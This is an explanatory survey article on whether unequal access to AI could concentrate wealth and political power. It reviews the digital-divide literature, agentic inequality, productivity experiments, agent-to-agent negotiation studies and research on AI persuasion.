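# Unequal Access to AI and the Concentration of Wealth and Power

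## What the claim says and where it came from

The claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may widen the economic gap between the people who own it, or have the best of it, and everyone else. The winners would then turn their money into political power, and the courts, legislatures, regulators and tax offices that nation-states use to hold the powerful to account would be too weak to stop them. Serious counterarguments are that cheap AI can give ordinary people expertise that only the rich could buy before, and that governments can use AI to tax, police and administer better than they do now.

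In this debate, augmentation means that a person or organisation uses AI to do more or better work than they could unaided. Automation means that machines replace people at a task. An AI-augmented elite would be a small group of people who have much more economic or political capability than others because of their access to AI or ownership of it.

### Four claims in one

People who worry about AI and inequality usually mean one of four things, and they often switch between them mid-argument.

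One part of the claim is that some people get better AI than others. For this to matter, price, skill or law has to keep most people from using frontier models (the most capable AI models in existence at a given time), and the better model has to produce better results in something people care about. If a free model fills in a tax form as well as an expensive one does, the gap in access is harmless. AI sometimes raises weaker performers' results more than stronger performers', a pattern known as the levelling effect. Where this happens, equal access would narrow the gaps between people, so it matters a great deal whether access is equal.

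The claim that owners of AI gain at workers' expense is separate, and it doesn't require unequal access. Every worker in a country could have the same excellent AI and still lose if employers find that the AI can do the job without them. The claim does require automation to outpace augmentation and the creation of new work. Economists express part of this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. The claim also requires that a few people own the machines, since the gain would spread if everybody's pension fund held them.

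The next step in the claim is from wealth to political control. Very rich people already live in democracies without ruling them, so something would have to change. Fortunes might grow so large that the usual limits stop working, or AI might take over jobs for which the powerful have always needed willing people. The rich would also have to want roughly the same things, since billionaires who fund opposing parties partly offset each other's influence.

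The last claim is that states lose the ability to check any of this. For that to happen, state capacity (a government's practical ability to tax, regulate, enforce law and deliver services) must fall relative to the companies it is supposed to govern. People can easily confuse this with the worry that citizens lose control of the state, but state capacity can rise while citizens' control falls. For example, a government that runs its police and tax office on AI might be stronger than any before it and answer to fewer people.

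Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others. If a survey finds that well-paid people use AI more, we can't infer from it who will own the data centres, and we can't infer from either fact who will write the laws.

### Measuring income and power

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people as payment for work. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of assets such as companies, machines, buildings and land. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group divides its income or wealth, from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it, take the average difference between two people drawn at random and divide by twice the mean. For $n$ people with incomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$:

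$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

A toy economy shows how the measures are related. Nine workers earn equal wages and a tenth person owns all the capital. Total income is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so each worker gets about 6.7 and the owner gets 40. The Gini coefficient is 0.3. Then machines take over part of the work, total income doubles to 200 and the labour share falls to 40%. Each worker now gets about 8.9, a third more than before, while the owner gets 120 and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.5. The owner has gained at the workers' expense in share of income, but not in pay. If all ten people had earned equal wages and owned equal amounts of capital, the Gini coefficient would have been zero both times, whatever the labour share.

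Power is harder to measure. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This definition covers both power to do things and power over people. Everyone can gain power to do things at the same time, as the nine workers do when they can buy more than before, but they can't all gain power over people, because one person's power to command requires someone else to obey. The same nine workers may find that a threat to strike no longer frightens the owner.

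Another sociologist, Michael Mann, sorts power by its source. Ideological power rests on what people believe and whom they listen to, economic power on control of production and exchange, military power on organised force, and political power on control of the state. People can use each kind to gain some of the others, but often with difficulty. A preacher with millions of followers may have no budget, and a general whom thousands obey may be unable to get rich or win an election. The scheme is useful here because all four sources have so far depended on the cooperation of many people, as audiences, workers, soldiers and officials, and AI could in principle replace any of these. Even so, a would-be ruler would need many things to go right. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where a small group acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and then entrenches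 the result so firmly that nobody can contest or reverse it.

### From the knowledge gap to the upgraded elite

People suspected long before AI that a new source of information most helps those who need it least. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as more news flows into a society, people of higher social status take it in faster, so the knowledge gap grows. Under this hypothesis, the poor still learn, but more slowly. They gave five reasons. Educated people read better, already know more about the topic, talk to more people who follow it, and are more likely to seek out news about it. Newspapers and magazines, which carried most science news at the time, were also written for them.

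Their most striking evidence came from four polls between 1949 and 1965 that asked Americans whether man would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. The share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached only 38% among people with a grade-school education. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of the reverse, whether the gap is smaller without newspapers. In a community without its papers, college-educated people outscored high-school-educated people by 0.44 points on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby community where the paper still came out, the difference was 1.08. Neither result is strong. None of the polls measured what respondents had read, and the two communities already differed in size, industry and social status. The hypothesis also assumes that the better-off have not yet reached the point of diminishing returns,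 because once nearly all of them know something, the others can only catch up. This condition matters a good deal for AI.

In the 1990s the worry shifted from newspapers to internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the phrase "digital divide" in the title of a 1998 report and published new figures the next year. According to NTIA's *Household Access*, 26.2% of American households had internet access in 1998, and those with incomes above $75,000 were more than seven times as likely to have it as those below $10,000. Between 1997 and 1998 access grew by 45% among Black households and by 41% among white ones, but the gap widened from 13.5 to 18.6 percentage points because white households started from a higher base. Black households were therefore catching up in growth rate while falling further behind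 in percentage points, and charts of AI adoption can mislead in the same way. By contrast, the Black-white gap in telephone access narrowed from 10.6 points in 1994 to 7.9 in 1998, when about 94% of all households had a telephone.

Internet access spread quickly after that, and researchers began to look for differences among people who were already online. For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), Eszter Hargittai asked some sixty randomly chosen internet users from suburban New Jersey to find things on the web and recorded their screens. The time they took varied widely. Later, van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch population about what they had got out of being online. People of higher social status got more, and greater internet use did not explain the difference. Researchers now speak of three levels of digital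 divide, which *A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy?* (2025) lists as access, skill and benefit. The history suggests that gaps in access can close as a technology matures while gaps in benefit persist, though the Dutch survey doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the internet and how much from already being well-off.

All of this work concerned who gains more. In a talk on his book *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) asked who would still matter. He suggested that kings had wrongly thought themselves abler than peasants, but that bioengineering and brain-computer interfaces might make such a difference real and split humankind into biological castes. Meanwhile, AI would create a "useless class". His political argument rests on the self-interest of rulers. Even Hitler and Stalin paid for schools, hospitals and vaccinations, because they needed millions of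 healthy soldiers and workers. A class that armies and employers don't need has "no military or economic usefulness and, therefore, also no political power". In a passage from the book quoted in The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all*, Harari adds that some elites may then prefer "upgrading a handful of superhumans beyond the norm".

The argument depends on the word "therefore", and Harari's own example weakens that inference. By his account, the best armies had already stopped needing the masses by 2017, yet the masses in those countries still had the vote and the welfare state. One could answer that the economy still needed them, and that the real test will come when neither the army nor the economy does. Harari also expected the outcome to differ from place to place. He thought Sweden would probably tax its companies and look after its people, but nobody in California would pay a basic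 income to unemployed textile workers in Bangladesh. The upgraded bodies are the most speculative part, but the argument about usefulness doesn't depend on them, because an elite could pull ahead with ordinary brains and better software.

### Agentic inequality

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. Unlike a newspaper or a web browser, which does nothing until somebody uses it, an agent can keep working while its user sleeps. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine agentic inequality, by which they mean the differences in power and outcomes that may come from differences in the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

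Availability has two layers. An agent has to exist for a given person at all, which depends on sellers, regulation and infrastructure, and the person has to be able to use it, which depends on price, language and digital skill. Access to a model is not yet access to an agent, because an agent also needs the software that lets a model carry out tasks, and a few providers control most of the good software of that kind. (Some people also simply decide against agents, so not every gap is a barrier.)

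Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition, and the tools it can use. Disposition means tendencies such as aggressiveness, which may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence determines how hard a task the agent can manage, and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Falling prices might spread intelligence widely without spreading tool use as widely, because banks and software platforms could still choose whose agents may connect to them.

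Quantity matters because many agents can try many approaches at once. The three dimensions multiply up to a point, since the other two are useless without access, and a large team gains more if each member is good. But Sharp and colleagues point out that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, so quantity can also make up for quality. When the agents are near-copies of each other, their outputs overlap, and each additional agent contributes much less. Gains compound when the agents differ and coordinate well, which takes skill and money to arrange.

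There are two reasons to treat an agent as more than a better tool. First, a user's time limits what a tool can produce. A faster word processor still needs a writer at the keyboard, whereas running a hundred agents is more like directing a workforce. Second, agents can bid, negotiate and plan against other people's agents at machine speed, so a contest that used to depend on what two people did may depend on whose agents are better. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect will carry over to agents, because the studies that found it gave workers a tool to use, while agents can run whole workflows with little human input.

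Suppose three people are looking for flats in the same city. A nurse with no AI agent reads the listings after work and writes to two or three landlords. A teacher has a free agent that watches the listings all day and drafts good applications until it reaches its usage limit. An investor has a thousand frontier agents. Some read every listing and planning notice in the city, some estimate how long each landlord can afford to leave a flat empty, and others negotiate with all the landlords at once. The teacher has a much better chance than the nurse, but both may still lose the flat to the investor. If all three instead want to claim a tax refund, the teacher's free agent does this about as well as the investor's thousand, and only the nurse is at a disadvantage. Agentic inequality should therefore matter most where people compete for the same thing, and least where a good-enough agent gets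 everyone what they are owed.

Equally capable agents would not quite solve the problem either. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study of agents that act for people, found large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what one really wants. This looks like a new form of the skill divide of 2001. On the other side, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that there is some early evidence that weaker agents lose to stronger ones, but leaves open whether this is any worse than existing inequality. Agents could also loosen online platforms' hold over their users. Sharp and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, likewise think that widely available agents could narrow gaps, for example by claiming benefits for people who now give up on the forms.

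### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments are the best way to find out whether AI itself causes a difference. Researchers randomly choose who gets AI and compare their results with those of people who don't. But most experiments last hours or weeks and use whatever model was current, and no participants lose jobs or start rival companies as a result. These experiments can help show whether better AI gives better results, but they provide almost no evidence about who will own it.

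Usage data cover far more people in their ordinary lives, and can show who has AI and how much they use it. But as in the Dutch internet survey, it is hard to separate the effects of the technology from those of the money and schooling its users already had. Statistics on pay and wealth have the same problem, and they are published late.

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions. In the ten-person economy above, the outcome depended on who held the capital. That is useful to know, but the model can't predict who will hold it in 2035. Case studies, such as one of a dispute between a government and an AI company, can show that something is possible and how it happened. They are weak evidence of how often it will happen, and people tend to study the dramatic cases.

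Evidence about unprecedented events, such as a permanent seizure of power with the help of AI, consists mostly of argument, historical analogy and expert judgement. A survey can show what experts believe and how far they disagree, but it can't show that they are right, because nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind and some of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that sell it.

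## Experiments that give everyone the same AI tool

In most early experiments that gave strong and weak performers the same AI tool, the weaker performers gained more. Newer results are more mixed, especially for work that requires deciding what to do with the AI's answer.

### The levelling effect

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, among them marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5, and got permission to use it. People in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI. The control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group 11 minutes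 less. Grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Among people given ChatGPT, those with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, those with high first grades still scored high, and both groups finished about ten minutes faster.

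This result is less encouraging than it sounds because of how participants used ChatGPT. A third submitted its first answer unchanged, most of the others barely edited it, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. So the gap narrowed largely because people handed in ChatGPT's work. The weaker writers had not improved, and an employer who noticed might question whether the job needed a human writer at all.

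Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found an effect closer to teaching. They studied 5,172 customer support staff, mostly in the Philippines, who answered questions about business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an older model, suggested replies during chats, which staff could use or ignore. The tool was not assigned at random. Training places were scarce, so staff got it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose who went first. People who got the tool had already been solving more problems per hour than those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each person's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among staff who didn't have it.

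Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by 36% among the least skilled fifth of staff. The rate did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth, who solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. This is probably because the tool's makers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so weaker staff could pick up their best colleagues' habits while the best staff had little to learn from it. Staff seem to have retained some of what they learned. When the tool broke down, those who had followed its suggestions closely still worked faster than before they had it, though breakdowns were rare and this estimate is noisy.

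Among programmers, the levelling effect is less certain than people often suggest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials from 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers. The tool was GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft had data on experience. On three measures of output, newer employees there improved by 27% to 39% and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%, but the difference was not large enough on any measure to rule out chance.

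More recent experiments make the effect harder to dismiss. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen support staff an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Ratings rose among the staff whom customers had rated lowest before the trial. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the gap narrowed partly because the best staff got worse. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each one. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

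All of these participants had already got through some employer's hiring process, or at least through college. The gap between strong and weak support workers may not be a good guide to the gap between people with different amounts of schooling, which matters most in debates about inequality. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults outside any firm in late 2025. Each got an email from a fictional boss, used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

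Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree outscored the rest by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, their lead was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Both groups improved with AI, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked questions about the same problem. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, so AI had not simply replaced their own thinking. But they now trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200 standard deviations. People who relied heavily on the assistant scored well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard.

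### When stronger performers gain more

The most important counterexample comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and car washes, and tracked their revenues and profits during 2023. Half, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got written training guides. On average, the AI made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been in the bottom half before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those in the top half may have done more than 15% better.

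As far as the researchers could tell, stronger and weaker owners asked about similar things and got similar advice, which mixed generic suggestions with specific ones. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers explain that the two groups differed in which advice they followed. Weaker owners more often cut their prices or paid for advertising, and didn't get enough new business to cover the cost. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their situation. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

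This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead suggested that weaker owners asked for help with harder tasks. The trial assigned AI at random, so it is decent evidence that AI affected the two groups differently. It doesn't show that good judgement caused the difference, because judgement was not assigned at random and the stronger owners may also have had more cash to try things with, or better locations. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, in *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, that human coaches may help to fill the gap, and that the AI adviser costs only a few dollars per person to run. If he is right, the harm to weaker owners might be cheap to fix.

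Two differences could explain why the Argentine and Kenyan experiments point in opposite directions, even though both were about solving business problems. Anyone could solve the Argentine task from the documents provided, whereas a car wash owner in Kenya had to choose among GPT-4's suggestions using knowledge of the street and the customers that GPT-4 lacked. The Argentine experiment also graded the quality of a written reply, while the Kenyan one measured how much money the business made. A clear, well-argued email recommending a price cut might get a good mark even if the cut would hurt the business.

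Skill at using AI may matter separately from skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional materials or a language model. People who were skilled at getting good answers from the model and checking them gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or even lost. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would gain. Results varied less when participants also got concept maps, which are diagrams of how the ideas in a subject connect, so better instructions can probably fix some of the disadvantage. Cruces and colleagues also cite Roldan's experiment at a university debating competition, where, as in bargaining, one side wins at the other's expense. In that experiment, AI helped the abler debaters more.

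(A 2024 paper that reported large gains for the best materials scientists and little for the rest still turns up in this debate. It should carry no weight, because MIT disowned it in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.)

A fairly simple explanation can reconcile these results. Suppose a job consists of drafting and checking. If AI takes over the drafting, workers' drafting skill stops mattering and their checking skill matters more. Bad drafters who check well will gain most, while people who are bad at both will gain something but stay behind. If a later AI can also do the checking, that gap closes too, and employers may no longer need the worker. Cruces and colleagues describe a similar model, built by Benzell and Myers, in which the outcome depends on which tasks AI can do and on whether the people who are good at one task are also good at the others. Inequality doesn't have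 to rise or fall steadily as AI improves.

### From autocomplete to agents

Programmers were early users of AI agents, so they provide the best available evidence on what happens when AI goes from suggesting work to doing it. Most of this evidence is observational. One exception is a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that AI tools from early 2025 made them 19% slower, although they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster. The trial included no beginners for comparison and the tools are now out of date, so it is weak support for the levelling effect, although it is sometimes cited as such. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, has since had trouble with newer trials because developers chose which tasks to include. If they leave out the tasks they would hate to do without AI,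 a trial will understate how much AI helps.

Data from a much larger group contradict the pattern at Microsoft. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6%. According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet the experienced programmers got all of the measurable gain. But the developers in this study chose whether to use AI, and output was measured by contributions to online projects. The Microsoft trial counted tasks at work and assigned access at random, which makes it the better design for establishing cause and effect, even if its estimates are noisy.

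Experience may matter more with agents than it did with autocomplete. At Microsoft, less productive developers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions than more productive ones did. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied users of Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, and found that experienced people accepted more. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that 6.6 more years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post by Schulz on Cursor's website, says experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding. Acceptance rates don't measure how much developers benefit, and Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting its agent. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a developer using an agent has to specify a whole job and then judge a large amount of finished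 work, while autocomplete only requires recognising a good next line.

Figures from the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Who the Agent Rewards*, seem to support the same conclusion, though they measure who succeeds with an agent rather than who gains from one. Fifteen percent of novices' coding sessions with an agent ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. But a novice who would never have got the program to work alone gains a great deal by succeeding 15% of the time.

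*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds mixed evidence on how their benefits vary with experience. Junior developers appear to benefit more. For senior developers, some studies report smaller gains, some no effect and some losses, while one suggests that only experienced developers benefit.

### How the same tool can narrow one gap and widen another

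Nearly all of these studies measure how well or how fast people do a given amount of work. Agents also change how much work one person can take on. MIT Sloan describes research on more than 100,000 developers in which autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of finished products did not rise as much. If some people can direct many more agents than others, pay gaps may not narrow even if AI narrows the differences in how well people do each task.

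Suppose two freelance bookkeepers can each handle ten jobs a week. Clients pay the stronger one $100 a job and the weaker one $60, because the weaker one makes more mistakes. Then both get the same AI agents, which do most of the work and catch most of the mistakes. The weaker bookkeeper's jobs are now worth $100 each and the stronger one's $110. But the bookkeepers still have to check the agents' work. The stronger one spots errors quickly and can check 30 jobs a week, while the weaker one can check 12.

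| | Pay per job | Jobs per week | Weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, before AI | $100 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Weaker, before AI | $60 | 10 | $600 |
| Stronger, with AI | $110 | 30 | $3,300 |
| Weaker, with AI | $100 | 12 | $1,200 |

The gap per job has shrunk from $40 to $10, and an experiment that gave each of them one job would report a strong levelling effect. The gap in weekly earnings has grown from $400 to $2,100. It has also grown in relative terms. If $p$ is pay per job and $n$ the number of jobs, the ratio of the stronger bookkeeper's earnings to the weaker one's is

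$$\frac{E_s}{E_w} = \frac{p_s}{p_w} \times \frac{n_s}{n_w}$$

The relative gap was 1.67 × 1 = 1.67 before AI and is 1.1 × 2.5 = 2.75 with it. It widens whenever the stronger bookkeeper can handle more than about 1.5 times as many jobs as the weaker one (1.67 divided by 1.1).

This is arguably a good outcome if there are enough clients for 42 jobs a week at the new prices, since the weaker bookkeeper still earns twice as much as before. If prices halve, the weaker bookkeeper earns $600 again and the stronger one earns $1,650. If there are still only 20 jobs a week, the stronger bookkeeper can do them all and the weaker one may earn nothing. But if the agents become good enough to check their own work, both bookkeepers might handle 30 jobs a week, and the stronger would earn $3,300 and the weaker $3,000. Levelling per task would then also level their pay, at least for as long as clients still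 want a bookkeeper.

### What these experiments leave out

Some of the tasks were short (the Argentine participants took 21 minutes on average) and unusually easy to hand to an AI. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks suited ChatGPT because they required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and participants could describe them in a short prompt. The field trials lasted for months, but most of the randomised evidence comes from models no newer than GPT-4.1, which is far behind the agents people use now. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect will carry over to agents, and no randomised trial described here tests this directly.

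Access is equal in these experiments only because the researchers or the employer supplied the tool, and often training as well. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, one short session introducing people to ChatGPT raised the share using it at work two months later to 42%, compared with 27% in an otherwise similar control group. But some people don't use a tool even when it is offered to them. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, although it was free to them and fitted into software they already used.

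The experiments also hold fixed most of what determines pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, how many workers the company needed, or whom it hired. They note that an employer who sees novices improve might hire more of them or look for an AI that replaces them. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which hiring for junior roles fell in industries exposed to AI. Prices don't change in an experiment either, since a few hundred faster writers are too few to affect the market price of press releases.

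The support company's best workers supplied the chats that made its assistant useful, though it barely raised their own productivity. The novices got better at their jobs, but their employer decided whether they got higher pay or just higher targets.

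## Experiments in which stronger AI meets weaker AI or unaided people

When people haggle over a price or compete for votes, one side's gain is often the other's loss, so a good AI is less useful if the other side has a better one. In experiments, people with better AI agents have usually got somewhat better prices, and AI has been more persuasive than expert humans with people who agreed to talk to it. The size of either advantage outside experiments is far less certain.

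### A market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI model Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person got a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone, and one employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

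The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know this. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

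In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% to 13% of the price per deal. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Some of the difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the researchers couldn't randomise which deals went through.

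People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is worrying if it holds up, because people who can't tell that they are losing have no reason to change agents. But 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference, and someone might reasonably prefer a book they wanted at $12 to a lamp they didn't want at $10.

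The sums were small and the participants were colleagues at an AI company, some of whom told their agents to be nice. The gap could be larger or smaller in a market of strangers. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on the results.

### Does the stronger model always win?

Simulated markets let researchers study many more deals, but they are less realistic. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, cars and homes with real retail prices. In the baseline deals, both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as buyers against the same seller, and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. Their profits as sellers must have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same. The comparison rests on only 39 deals per pairing, and the average price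 was about $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect expensive homes.

Richer users sometimes did worse. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of agents with tight budgets. But weak models sometimes exceeded their users' budgets, most often when those budgets were low. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices but closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made more profit than o3 as a seller.

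*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Project Deal. It reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer who resells it for $60 had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more of the joint profit. GPT-5.2 took 52% when it bought from the smaller GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini took 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

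The pattern did not hold between companies. When selling to other companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the joint profit and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27%, although both were their makers' flagships. General ability therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a model bargains. The tests between companies used only flagships, so they don't show whether a weak model from one company can beat a strong one from another.

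Patience mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly a deal lost value to each side as the talks dragged on. If $\delta$ is an agent's patience and $\pi$ the profit it agrees in round $t$, the deal is worth

$$U = \delta^{\,t-1}\pi$$

A $100 profit in round three is worth $81 to an agent with a patience of 0.9, and $16 to one with a patience of 0.4. Changing the agents' patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while swapping which side had the stronger OpenAI model moved it by 17. This could help people with cheap agents, since anyone can tell an agent to act patiently. But the agents in this experiment had no reason to doubt what they knew about each other's patience, whereas a real landlord may find out that a family has to move by Friday. People with savings can also afford to wait, whatever AI they use.

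Other experiments suggest that the agents of 2026 were rather crude negotiators. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models against a programmed opponent. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much of the gain they captured. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. Opening offers largely determined the result. If that holds generally, some of a better agent's advantage may be easy to copy.

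### What 2% could cost a household

Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and agents come to negotiate a third of it. If its weaker agent pays 2% more than a stronger one would, the household loses $400 a year. If agents negotiated everything it bought, it would lose $1,200.

Now suppose that a stronger agent costs $20 a month more, or $240 a year, and avoids the whole loss. It pays for itself only if it negotiates more than $12,000 of purchases a year:

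$$\frac{\$240}{0.02} = \$12{,}000$$

The household above should buy it, but a household that spends $30,000 and lets its agent negotiate a third of that should not, because it would pay $240 to save $200. Both choices are sensible, but they leave the better-off household with better prices.

The true cost could be much lower, because most shops don't haggle and today's cheap agents may be closer to the best ones than GPT-3.5 was to DeepSeek-R1. It could be higher for second-hand goods and other things without a list price, as in Project Deal. Selling may matter more than shopping, because the most valuable thing most households sell is their work. If agents negotiated salaries, a 7% loss on a $50,000 salary would be $3,500 a year, though none of these experiments involved real wages.

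### AI against expert persuaders

Rich people and organisations already buy political persuasion through advertising, lobbying and campaign staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

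| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

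In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

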